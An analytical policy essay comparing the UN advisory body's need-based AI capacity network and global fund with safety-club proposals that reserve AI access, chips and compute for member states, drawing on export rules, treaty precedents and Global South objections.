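# The UN advisory body's proposals for sharing AI's benefits by need, compared with access reserved for members

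## The advisory body and the idea of access as a reward for joining

Artificial intelligence depends on skilled people, large data sets, trained models, and the computing power ("compute") used to train and run them, and few countries have much of these. Diplomats and researchers have proposed several ways of spreading them more widely, usually under the name "benefit sharing". The proposals differ in what entitles a country to a share. The United Nations' proposals of September 2024 would help countries because they lack the means to use AI. A number of academic proposals, most of them slightly older, would give access to countries that had joined an international safety regime and kept its rules.

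### The advisory body

The UN proposals came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed such a body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and formed it in October 2023. Its members had experience in government, companies, universities and civil society, but they served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not represent the position of any government or employer. According to the body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), members held 18 "deep dives" on single issues with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, polled about 350 experts on risks and about 120 on opportunities, and met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore.

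The report reflects a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it, so membership of the body is weak evidence that a person favoured any particular proposal. The report is expert advice to the Secretary-General and does not bind any state.

The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network, a global fund for AI, a global framework for AI training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Of these, the network and the fund would move resources to countries. The network would link training centres that also offer compute and data, and the fund would collect money and contributions in kind. Both are meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that have these resources and those that do not.

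Two figures in the United Nations report show why the members cared about that gap. They found that seven countries were parties to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives they examined outside the UN, while 118 were parties to none. They also found that developing countries host none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models, though they call this a proxy, since most such clusters lack the right chips. Even so, they wrote that the fund's purpose was "not to guarantee access to advanced compute resources and capabilities".

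The advisory body also did not propose binding safety rules. It left monitoring, verification and enforcement for later, in case the risks of AI become more acute. A country could hardly lose help from the network or the fund for breaking rules that the plan does not create. The plan therefore lacks a compliance condition partly because it is so modest, and we cannot assume that help would remain unconditional if the UN later acquired a stronger regime.

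### How club access works

Under club access, only states that join a regime and follow its rules receive AI technology or its inputs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, sets out one version in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or single projects, as meeting minimum standards for civilian AI.

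The scheme depends on states that can withhold AI technology or access to large consumer markets. A few states host the firms that build the most advanced models, and the supply chain for specialised AI chips is highly concentrated. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, which would cut an outsider's AI industry off from its best customers. They would also refuse to export AI inputs, above all advanced chips, to uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues treat these export controls as optional. Under their proposal, certification is necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, so an exporting state could still turn a certified state away for reasons of its own.

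To earn its certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. The authors sketch a licensing system as one way to do this:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps in which researchers count training compute.
- AI firms that train models above a set amount of compute would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
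- Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need one too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects.

The figures are illustrations, and the authors expect the compute threshold to move as algorithms become more efficient.

National regulators would inspect the firms, and the IAIO would inspect the national regulators. The proposal divides the work this way because states with leading AI firms do not want an international inspectorate to learn those firms' secrets. A state too small or too poor to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, while its own courts and agencies kept the power to punish them. A state that broke the rules would lose its certificate. The IAIO would impose no penalty itself, but the trade laws of other members would then cut the state off from export markets and the supply of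 chips.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. The precedent is encouraging, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is imperfect because the great powers have broadly the same interests in aviation safety, while their interests in AI diverge.

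Punishing an outsider also means losing trade with it, so each member would rather leave the job to the others. The proposed solution is to make the trade restrictions a requirement for certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so political effort would be needed to avoid enforcement rather than to arrange it. This stronger version would be harder to launch. It would also be brittle, since the exit of one key state could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the regime.

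Trager and colleagues use the word "club" more narrowly, for a small group of aligned states that set standards among themselves, which they contrast with their own global regime. They think a small club would be quicker to set up but have less legitimacy with everyone else. The IAIO still fits the broader sense of club access used here, because uncertified states don't get access. They also want the IAIO or a separate organisation to share safe AI technologies internationally, and they mention no membership test in their summary of that task, so a club can evidently make some benefits conditional and leave others open.

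### Two other proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They would give one highly secure international facility a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Every signatory would order the cloud companies on its territory to block other training runs above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP again the suggested threshold.

Most of what the consortium produced would go to members only. They would first receive scientific and medical results, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country, and later a share of the economic gains if the facility succeeded in building safe general-purpose systems. Members would also impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment against states that refused to sign, or that signed and did not comply. Non-members could still use narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging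 or fraud detection, which the moratorium does not cover. They would also benefit from any reduction in catastrophic risk, since nobody can confine that to members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that security may require broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so some members might not have access to that research. They do not address whether any of this is politically feasible.

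*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", whose condition appears to concern the development of AI rather than access to it. Above a compute threshold, states would require audits of models and of the firms that build them, and would pause a model's development if AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. Cloud companies would have to report on their customers, and governments would track the supply of chips. None of the listed provisions gives members a benefit that outsiders lack. The paper's conclusion names benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for an agreement of this kind, but leaves their design to others. It also acknowledges that benefit sharing matters for reasons other than recruiting signatories.

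### When joining pays

Whether a club attracts members depends on a comparison that each state can make for itself. Let V be the value of the access that members get, C the cost of complying with the rules, and O the value of what the state can obtain outside. The state gains from joining if

V − C > O.

For example, suppose access is worth 10 to a state and the burden of compliance is 6, so membership has a net value of 4. The state joins if outside suppliers offer an alternative worth 2, but stays out if they offer one worth 5, even though the club's technology is twice as valuable.

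A club that wants the reluctant state to join can offer more, reduce the burden of compliance, or persuade other suppliers to hold back. The IAIO's monitoring service is meant to reduce the burden. If the burden falls from 6 to 4, membership yields 6 and beats the outside offer of 5. To hold suppliers back, existing export control regimes for missile and nuclear technology have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. If such a policy brings the outside offer down from 5 to 2, the state joins and ends up with 4, less than the 5 it had before. Two clubs can therefore have the same members even though one has made them better off and the other has only made it worse to be outside.

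A state could also join and then secretly skip compliance, which would save it the full 6. Suppose inspectors catch such a member with probability p, and that it then falls back at once on outside supply worth 2. It can expect 10(1 − p) + 2p from cheating and 4 from complying, so complying is the better choice only if p is at least 0.75. With outside supply worth 3, that threshold rises to about 0.86. A longer exclusion would lower both thresholds, but better outside supply would still make states less willing to join and members more willing to cheat.

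Help given on the basis of need, such as the UN fund would provide, can undermine a club to the extent that it duplicates what the club provides. A country gets this help whether or not it joins, so help that adds to club access raises the value of both choices equally. Suppose the state with an outside offer of 2 also receives UN help worth 3. If the help is useful on top of club access, joining yields 7 and staying out yields 5, so the state still joins. If the help duplicates club access, joining yields 4 and staying out yields 5, so the state stays out. A fund that does not aim to guarantee advanced compute looks closer to the first case, at least for a club whose main attraction is advanced chips.

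### The American tier rule

Nobody has built an IAIO. The nearest thing to club access so far has been a national export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Kharon, a risk-data company, describes it as a worldwide, three-tier licensing framework for shipments of high-end chips and certain AI models. The rule limited the types and quantity of AI technology that could go abroad, but trusted partners qualified for exceptions from the licence requirements, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as letting destinations and firms receive the most advanced US models, and the large chip clusters needed to train them, if they were willing to accept certain safety and security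 measures.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day the bureau, which runs US export controls, warned industry of the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Any American club would have to compete with outside supply, including those chips.

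The rule was not repealed for another year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Lawyers at Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the tier rule remained legally in effect. Commerce formally repealed it in November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

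Meanwhile, US policy had moved to conditions that involved payment but no safety commitment. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to a 25% tariff and to President Trump's offer to let approved Chinese customers buy H200-class chips in return for 25% of the revenue.

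The current policy dates from 15 November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The rule's stated purpose is to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using chips in third countries' data centres, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms. Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers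 with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt from the new requirement in those five countries, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The members of a treaty club negotiate its rules and accept the same obligations, but an export rule treats countries only as destinations. The US government wrote these terms alone and changed course three times between May 2025 and November 2026. No international body judged whether a country belonged in its tier. Brazil and Malaysia cannot apply for anything like certification, because the November rule excludes buyers based on where they have their headquarters, and neither government can change that by passing an AI safety law.

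The contrast would be weaker under a club like the IAIO, whose certificate makes a state eligible for chips without entitling it to them. The state in the earlier example values access at 10, gives up 6 to comply and can get 2 outside. If it sees an even chance that exporters will refuse it even if it joins, it expects 6 from joining, the average of 10 and 2. Complying would cancel that gain, so the state does better to stay out and keep the 2.

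## What the network and the fund would provide, and on what conditions

A country would not need a safety certificate to use the advisory body's network or fund, but other conditions would apply.

### The capacity development network

The network's centres would be affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The advisory body expected the network to build on existing projects such as the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched. Universities and companies that offer training could join through the nearest regional centre.

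The network would serve public officials learning to govern AI, and researchers and social entrepreneurs applying AI to local problems. Suppose a university team without suitable computers wants a model that answers farmers' questions in a local language. Under the 2024 United Nations plan, the team could use a computing cluster elsewhere to tune an existing model on its own data, then test the result in a controlled environment called a "sandbox". Its younger members could take online courses or win fellowships at universities or technology companies.

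The members proposed a "distributed-CERN" rather than a single large facility. The name refers to the European physics laboratory near Geneva where many states pool their money, staff and equipment, but the machines would be spread across regions and open to time-sharing. The AI office in the UN Secretariat could help to match users with available machines. The proposal relies partly on spare capacity, since owners build high-performance computers for peak demand and leave some of them idle at other times. The members acknowledged that different machines do not work together easily, that demanding jobs are hard to schedule, and that urgent work such as weather forecasting must keep its priority. Most of these computers also lack the graphics processing units (GPUs) that advanced AI needs, so spare capacity would probably supply less than the proposal seems to imply.

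In a newer version of the idea, participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### The global fund

The fund would distribute some of its money through the network. Contributions in kind might include computing time from a cloud company, or models, data or staff time from a laboratory. Countries could then use these at less than the market price. The board would be independent, with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies.

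The members gave examples of what a "relatively modest fund" could buy. It could pay for a shared cluster where developers could train small and medium-sized models and adapt open-source models to local needs. It could also pay for high-quality data sets that no company has a commercial reason to produce, and for a repository of models and data that anyone working on development could use.

The network and the fund would stop well short of providing the most advanced AI. The members thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and they added that more compute may not always be the answer. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford, describes how a given AI capability needs less compute as methods improve, while the compute used for the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. A modest shared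 cluster could therefore produce better models each year and still fall further behind the leading companies.

### Five tiers and a price

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states asked Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity. His reply in July 2025, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), developed the advisory body's outline into something closer to a budget and sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity".

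| Tier | Typical position | Main steps to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Few experts, weak infrastructure, little usable data and usually no national AI strategy | Minimum compute, data and skills, the ability to reuse trained models, and a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government, with early pilots in health, education or farming | More compute and proven uses of AI in priority sectors |
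| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, and some start-ups | Larger compute and data infrastructure, and finance for new companies |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services | The capacity to train large models and do frontier research |
| 4: AI developers | Home-grown foundation models and large domestic compute | None |

Guterres does not set numerical cut-offs between the tiers or assign countries to them, so a fund would have to decide which tier each country belongs in.

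To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls "minimum irreducible AI capacity", the lowest level of skills, compute, data, models and strategy from which it can start to develop AI. With this capacity it could, for example, pilot AI in its public services and send people who understand the technology to international negotiations. For compute, Guterres suggests a small amount of local hardware topped up with cloud services, whereas the advisory body had put more weight on shared clusters. Sharing should cost less per user, but local hardware leaves a country less exposed to decisions made abroad.

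The fund would give priority to tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1, because private investors rarely lend to countries at this stage. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other parties would guide its decisions, and independent technical panels would assess the investments. The fund could be temporary, with an exit strategy for when it had met its goals.

Guterres put the initial cost at $1–3 billion, enough to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he called for the top of that range in February 2026. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. Split evenly, the money would give each of them about $11–33 million for the whole period. The advisory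 body knew of a company in the Global South (the developing countries) that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a large language model.

The even split is only an illustration, since Guterres proposes to help a group of countries and doesn't say how many. With 30 recipients, the average would be $33–100 million. Their shares might not differ much, because he expects the minimum capacity to be of similar size in most countries at first. Either way, the money could pay for training, data and small models, but few recipients could afford even one training run of that size, and those that could would have little left for anything else.

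### Whether access is enough

Much of the money in this package would go to people, data and institutions, which makes sense if countries need more than access to a powerful model. The best current evidence that they do comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group that published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026. The panel found that access does not by itself ensure that a country benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages that have little digital text. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives African languages and Caribbean creoles as examples of languages that models handle poorly.

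A government that buys a chatbot for its clinics may therefore get a product that is less useful and less safe than the one sold to English speakers. The government may not know this unless somebody has tested the product with native speakers of the local language. The sandboxes and testing tools in the UN plan would help with this testing, but a licence for a better model alone would not.

The panel also describes cheaper ways to gain AI capacity than building a frontier model. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that countries can successfully adapt language models at modest cost, using open models, rented compute and curated local data. The panel found that data receive the least investment, even though they offer the most scope for reuse. Applications built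 for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

This supports the choice of what to fund, but it doesn't show that a UN fund would spend the money well. One of the success stories in Guterres's 2025 report is a German training programme for officials. More than 87% of its graduates supposedly "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An individual official does not usually implement a national strategy, and Guterres gives no comparison with countries that sent nobody, so we can learn little about the training from this figure.

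The advisory body's list of what the fund would finance also leaves out electricity and internet connections, although the body called them a prerequisite and supported calls to invest in them. In a survey for the advisory body, about 70 experts rated what holds poorer countries back in using AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Poor technological and communications infrastructure came first at 4.46, just ahead of compute at 4.44, while access to existing models scored 3.93. Guterres later counted energy and connectivity among the needs of a minimum compute infrastructure, which makes his $1–3 billion look even tighter.

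Another objection is that a UN fund would not fully free countries from dependence on foreign suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes the panel's own warning that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access while losing practical control. The article argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. This objection is strongest against donated cloud credits and weaker against local data sets and trained staff, which a country keeps if a supplier withdraws.

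### The conditions attached

The advisory body does not use the word "unconditional" in its recommendations for the network and the fund, or in the paragraphs explaining them. Calling the plan unconditional is an interpretation, and whether it is correct depends on which kind of condition is meant.

Eligibility would depend on need. The advisory body meant the shared compute for developers from countries with neither adequate capacity of their own nor the means to buy it, and Guterres would start with the lowest tiers. This condition could discourage states from joining a club. In the earlier example, a state gains 4 from joining a club, can get 2 outside it, and receives UN help worth 3. If it keeps the help either way, it prefers to join, because it gets 7 inside the club and 5 outside. But if membership raised its capacity so far that it no longer qualified for the help, it would get only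 4 by joining, compared with 5 outside, and would stay out. The effect would be weaker in practice, because chips alone do not move a country up a tier, but a fund could still deter membership unintentionally.

At least part of the money would probably come with performance conditions. Guterres suggests tying payments to milestones, on the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Under the Global Fund, national bodies design and run the programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and further money depends on reaching agreed targets and using the funds properly. Its record shows that donors will support such a system on a large scale, but not that the system works better than ordinary grants. Guterres also keeps ordinary grants as an option because they give tier 0 countries more predictable funding.

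Milestones also tend to favour countries that are already well run. Suppose a fund offers $20 million in four equal payments, the first immediately and each of the others when the country reaches a further milestone. A country with a 90% chance of reaching each milestone in turn can expect about $17 million. A country with a 60% chance can expect about $11 million, although its weaker administration may be why it needs the help.

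Separately from the fund, Guterres also lists "conditional debt forgiveness" as an option, in which a creditor would cancel a debt if the debtor invested an equivalent amount in AI. The Global Fund already runs swaps of this kind for health. Its *Debt2Health* explains that the creditor gives up repayment if the debtor puts all or part of the freed money into an agreed programme, and its *Innovative Finance* puts the total at about $330 million from 14 transactions. If a poor government owes $20 million and must spend only $10 million on the programme, it saves the other $10 million. If it must invest an equivalent amount, as in Guterres's option, it saves nothing overall, though the money goes into its own economy instead of to a creditor.

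Guterres would measure progress under such a swap by indicators such as compute installed, specialists trained and strategies adopted. These are easy to count, but the Scientific Panel found that figures for compute, models and training are only a partial measure. A government could meet all three of Guterres's targets and still have no institution able to use what it had bought.

The plan also restricts what recipients may do with the help. The advisory body wanted the fund to serve the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted for 2030 in areas such as health, hunger and education. It reserved the network's compute for local public-interest uses. The farming model would clearly qualify. The body did not list excluded uses, but a commercial chatbot with no public-interest purpose probably would not qualify.

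The advisory body suggested "reasonable usage fees" for the shared cluster, to help cover its running costs. Guterres suggests that companies could offer their services at a discount and gain new markets and a supply of skilled workers in return. A recipient that accepts such a discount might later find that its officials and developers know only one company's products.

The proposals do not require membership of an AI regime. Guterres invited all member states to offer centres for the network, and 14 had done so by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch Observatory's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists Brazil, China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Slovakia among them, and Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that the number had passed 20 by July. The centres, which provide the help, must be affiliated with the UN, but researchers could use the network even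 if their own country hosted no centre.

Compliance with safety rules is the hardest case. The advisory body wanted risk assessment and safety testing built into the shared training infrastructure, and suggested that capacity paid for by the fund could include a "governance stack" for this purpose. Anyone who trained a model there might have to run the tests. This requirement would apply to the project rather than the country, so a country with no AI safety law could still send a team, provided the team followed the procedure.

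The fund is also meant to give countries with different regulations an incentive to develop common templates for governing data, models and applications. Countries would face no compliance condition if the fund only paid for this work and let governments use the results, but they would if its board later reserved grants for countries that had adopted the templates.

Guterres's phrase "shared normative commitments" is less clear. He wants donated resources to align with these commitments and the network to be anchored in them, but he does not define them. On the narrowest reading, they cover what UN members have already accepted, such as the UN Charter and international human rights law. Even then, a donor on the steering committee could cite the phrase to oppose help for a government with a poor human rights record. A broader reading could include AI safety standards that states have not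 yet agreed on.

The advisory body wrote that if states one day needed a global mechanism to enforce limits on AI, it might include "sharing of benefits as part of the bargain", so benefits might then depend on compliance. It compared this, with reservations, to the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which states share peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that it will not be used in weapons. The network and fund it proposed do not depend on such a mechanism.

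The UN plan omits the conditions on which club access depends. A country could receive help without signing an AI treaty, passing a particular AI safety law, admitting international inspectors or restricting its trade with countries that refuse to do these things. The proposals also do not provide for cutting off a country for breaking an international AI safety rule. The plan is unconditional only in the sense that it lacks these conditions, and even this could change if donors gave "shared normative commitments" a stricter meaning when they wrote the fund's rules.

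## The case for equity and Global South objections to conditional access

The advisory body did not present its case for the network and the fund as a single argument, but we can assemble one from the United Nations report:

1. A country's ability to benefit from AI depends on skilled people, compute and data.
2. Countries hold these very unequally.
3. Some countries cannot obtain them without international support.
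4. Advanced economies have both the "capability and duty" to help.
5. Levelling the playing field is partly a question of fairness, and it is also in everyone's interest.

The conclusion is that countries should pool resources for those that go without.

The factual claims are mostly accurate. The advisory body found that no developing country hosted any of the top 100 computing clusters in 2024, and that only one African country hosted any of the top 300. A Costa Rican co-chair gave newer figures in July 2026 in *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. The United States held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries, including the other rich ones. The top-100 figure apparently does not count China as a developing country, although China negotiates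 alongside the developing countries at the UN.

Countries may not need outside help to get access to AI, since companies want customers and prices are falling. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) estimates that moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Companies may therefore reach many countries without a fund, but they will probably reach the poorest last.

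### Does a duty to help rule out conditions?

The advisory body asserted the duty in one sentence without arguing for it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes closing the AI divide a duty of international cooperation, not charity. They would judge any arrangement by who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in standards, and whether it builds capacity. But the covenant does not bind the United States, the country with the most compute, which has signed but not ratified it.

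There could still be a moral duty to share AI's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They appeal to human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where a person is born, the shared history of human knowledge, and injustice in the world economy.

Even if rich countries have such a duty, it may not require them to help without a safety condition. They could offer AI resources to every state that accepts the same rules and say that they had done their part. To rule this out, the argument also needs the premise that people keep their claim when their government refuses to sign. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to supplying this premise, because on their account the claim belongs to individuals. A farmer whose government stays out of an AI treaty probably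 had no say in that decision and needs advice on crops just as much as a farmer in a member state.

This reasoning supports a minimum level of help better than access to the most advanced AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the human rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that most present uses of AI are not necessary for human rights. Their other arguments apply beyond basic needs, but a claim to benefit from a technology does not include a claim to possess it. For example, a country could receive a medicine that an AI system helped discover without receiving the system itself.

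*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions another argument, that everyone should share AI's benefits because everyone bears some of its risk. This would also cover people in countries that refuse to sign, since a dangerous system abroad threatens them too. But the paper also notes that many international agreements are exchanges. The Nagoya Protocol, for example, is roughly an exchange of benefits for access to genetic resources.

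The appeal to common interest can support conditional help as well as unconditional help. The advisory body told advanced economies that they would gain a broader digital economy, skilled workers and data, and compared the fund to climate assistance that lets poorer countries join a global effort. These are incentives for donors rather than recipients. Suppose that helping a country is worth a net 3 to the donors, and that its signature on a safety agreement is worth another 5. Unconditional help gives them 3. If they demand the signature, they get 8 when the country agrees and nothing when it refuses, so the demand leaves them better off on average if the chance of refusal is below 62.5%. Self-interested donors would therefore often attach the condition, and those who argue for unconditional help on grounds of fairness have to explain why they should not.

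Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into three groups: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination, and geopolitics. The geopolitical motives include persuading states to adopt safety standards, reducing the pressure to race, improving collective security and winning allies. They associate the advisory body with development and self-determination, whereas a club mainly serves geopolitical aims. Dennis's co-authors include Jake Effoduh and Chinasa Okolo, who write about AI in the Global South. The paper treats conditional access as a legitimate option and also gives some of the best arguments against it.

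### Two different complaints

Some critics from the Global South object to restrictions on access, and others object to being excluded from making the rules. Someone who holds the second view could still accept a club that treated its members fairly.

The Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, called for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, delivered in May 2026. It warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined", but it did not reject all such measures. It also called any approach that excludes most of the world's population unacceptable. The statement does not mention a safety club, but it is reasonable to infer that the G77 would oppose one that refused chips to non-members.

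Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) is concerned with who holds power over AI and its rules, and does not assess clubs that reserve access for members. It also stresses that political systems, interests and hopes for AI differ widely across the Global South. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports a similar complaint about power, that corporate and government interests from the North captured the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris and that the participation of civil society from the South was largely symbolic.

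### Who writes the rules

The advisory body's figures on representation are the most common evidence for this complaint. The body examined the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries were party to none of these, including 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the Western group were party to at least one.

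The finding that only seven countries were party to every initiative in the sample is less informative. Those seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have qualified, because the sample includes a G7 statement. The figure of 118 countries party to none does not have this problem, although the advisory body noted that the initiatives are not always comparable and that some relied on invitations. The sample also leaves out UN agreements on AI, in which the 118 could take part.

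None of the seven initiatives made access to AI a reward for membership, so the figures show who would probably write a club's rules, not who has lost access under one. The American tier rule is a more direct example of conditional access. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) objects that the rule left Africa in the second tier, with limited access.

A club could respond to Global South objections by giving new members a vote, though the effect would depend on whether they could block a standard. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include more people while the same actors keep control of resources and decisions. The Global Dialogue in Geneva, which 170 countries attended in July 2026, is far more inclusive than the Bletchley summit but adopts no binding rules.

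The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances shows that developing countries can have a veto. The treaty restricts trade with outsiders in the substances it controls, much as an AI club would restrict chips. It also has a fund for developing countries, run by an executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. An AI club could copy this rule, but the United States and China would be giving a veto to countries with almost no compute, and they have more to lose over AI than they did over refrigerants.

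### Promises and the nuclear precedent

Voting rights are of limited use to states that never receive the technology they were promised. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a version for AI. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Detailed agreements and a permanent staff support the inspections, but Article IV sets no quantities or deadlines for the exchange and no penalty for suppliers that withhold what they could share.

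Non-nuclear states have long complained that exporters interpret the promise narrowly. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of sensitive technology, such as enrichment plants, including to states that had complied with the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual rules, although India had never signed the treaty. A state that had accepted inspections for decades could reasonably ask what it had gained in return. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the treaty's restrictions improved security but left inequalities that have become more contentious over time.

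Promises without a safety condition have a poor record too. Wiaterek and Snoeij note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that countries which supply genetic resources for medical research usually don't receive the resulting benefits, and that most have gained little from space technology despite the UN's appeals. Dennis and colleagues add that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. So conditions can't be blamed for every broken promise. Still, a country that has already complied with a condition loses more when the promise is broken.

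How much more depends on the terms. The state in the earlier example values access at 10, gives up 6 to comply and can get 2 outside the club. If the club fails to deliver, the state falls back on the outside supply but has still given up the 6. It therefore expects to gain from joining only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above 75%. If the club's failure also released the state from its obligations, so that it gave up nothing, it would expect to gain from joining at any chance of delivery above zero.

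The Montreal Protocol contains a weaker form of this guarantee. A developing country can report that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, which suspends the non-compliance procedure until the parties consider its case. An AI treaty could do the same for reporting duties and regulatory deadlines. It could hardly release a state from a ban on training dangerous models, so the guarantee would be weakest for the rules that other states care about most.

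### Conditions and sovereignty

In the 1980s and 1990s many developing countries could borrow from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank only if they cut public spending, sold state companies or opened their markets. Conditions on access to AI could be similarly intrusive. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of banning recipients from developing rival models and requiring them to use only the provider's cloud services. They also point to green technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol, where restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

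They also describe a more cynical possibility, in which a leading AI state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. The recipient would formally gain from the deal but might end up worse off than if the restriction had never existed. The joining condition does not account for this loss, because it compares membership only with the alternatives that remain.

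A safety condition can be easier to defend than the old loan conditions because it protects people in other countries, whereas a requirement to sell the national airline mainly affects the borrower. This difference suggests testing whether a condition reduces a risk that the supplied technology creates. Security rules for a data centre full of advanced chips would pass, but an exclusive cloud contract would not. External monitoring of how a country uses shared compute is a harder case, since it may prevent misuse but also limit the country's freedom to pursue its own aims.

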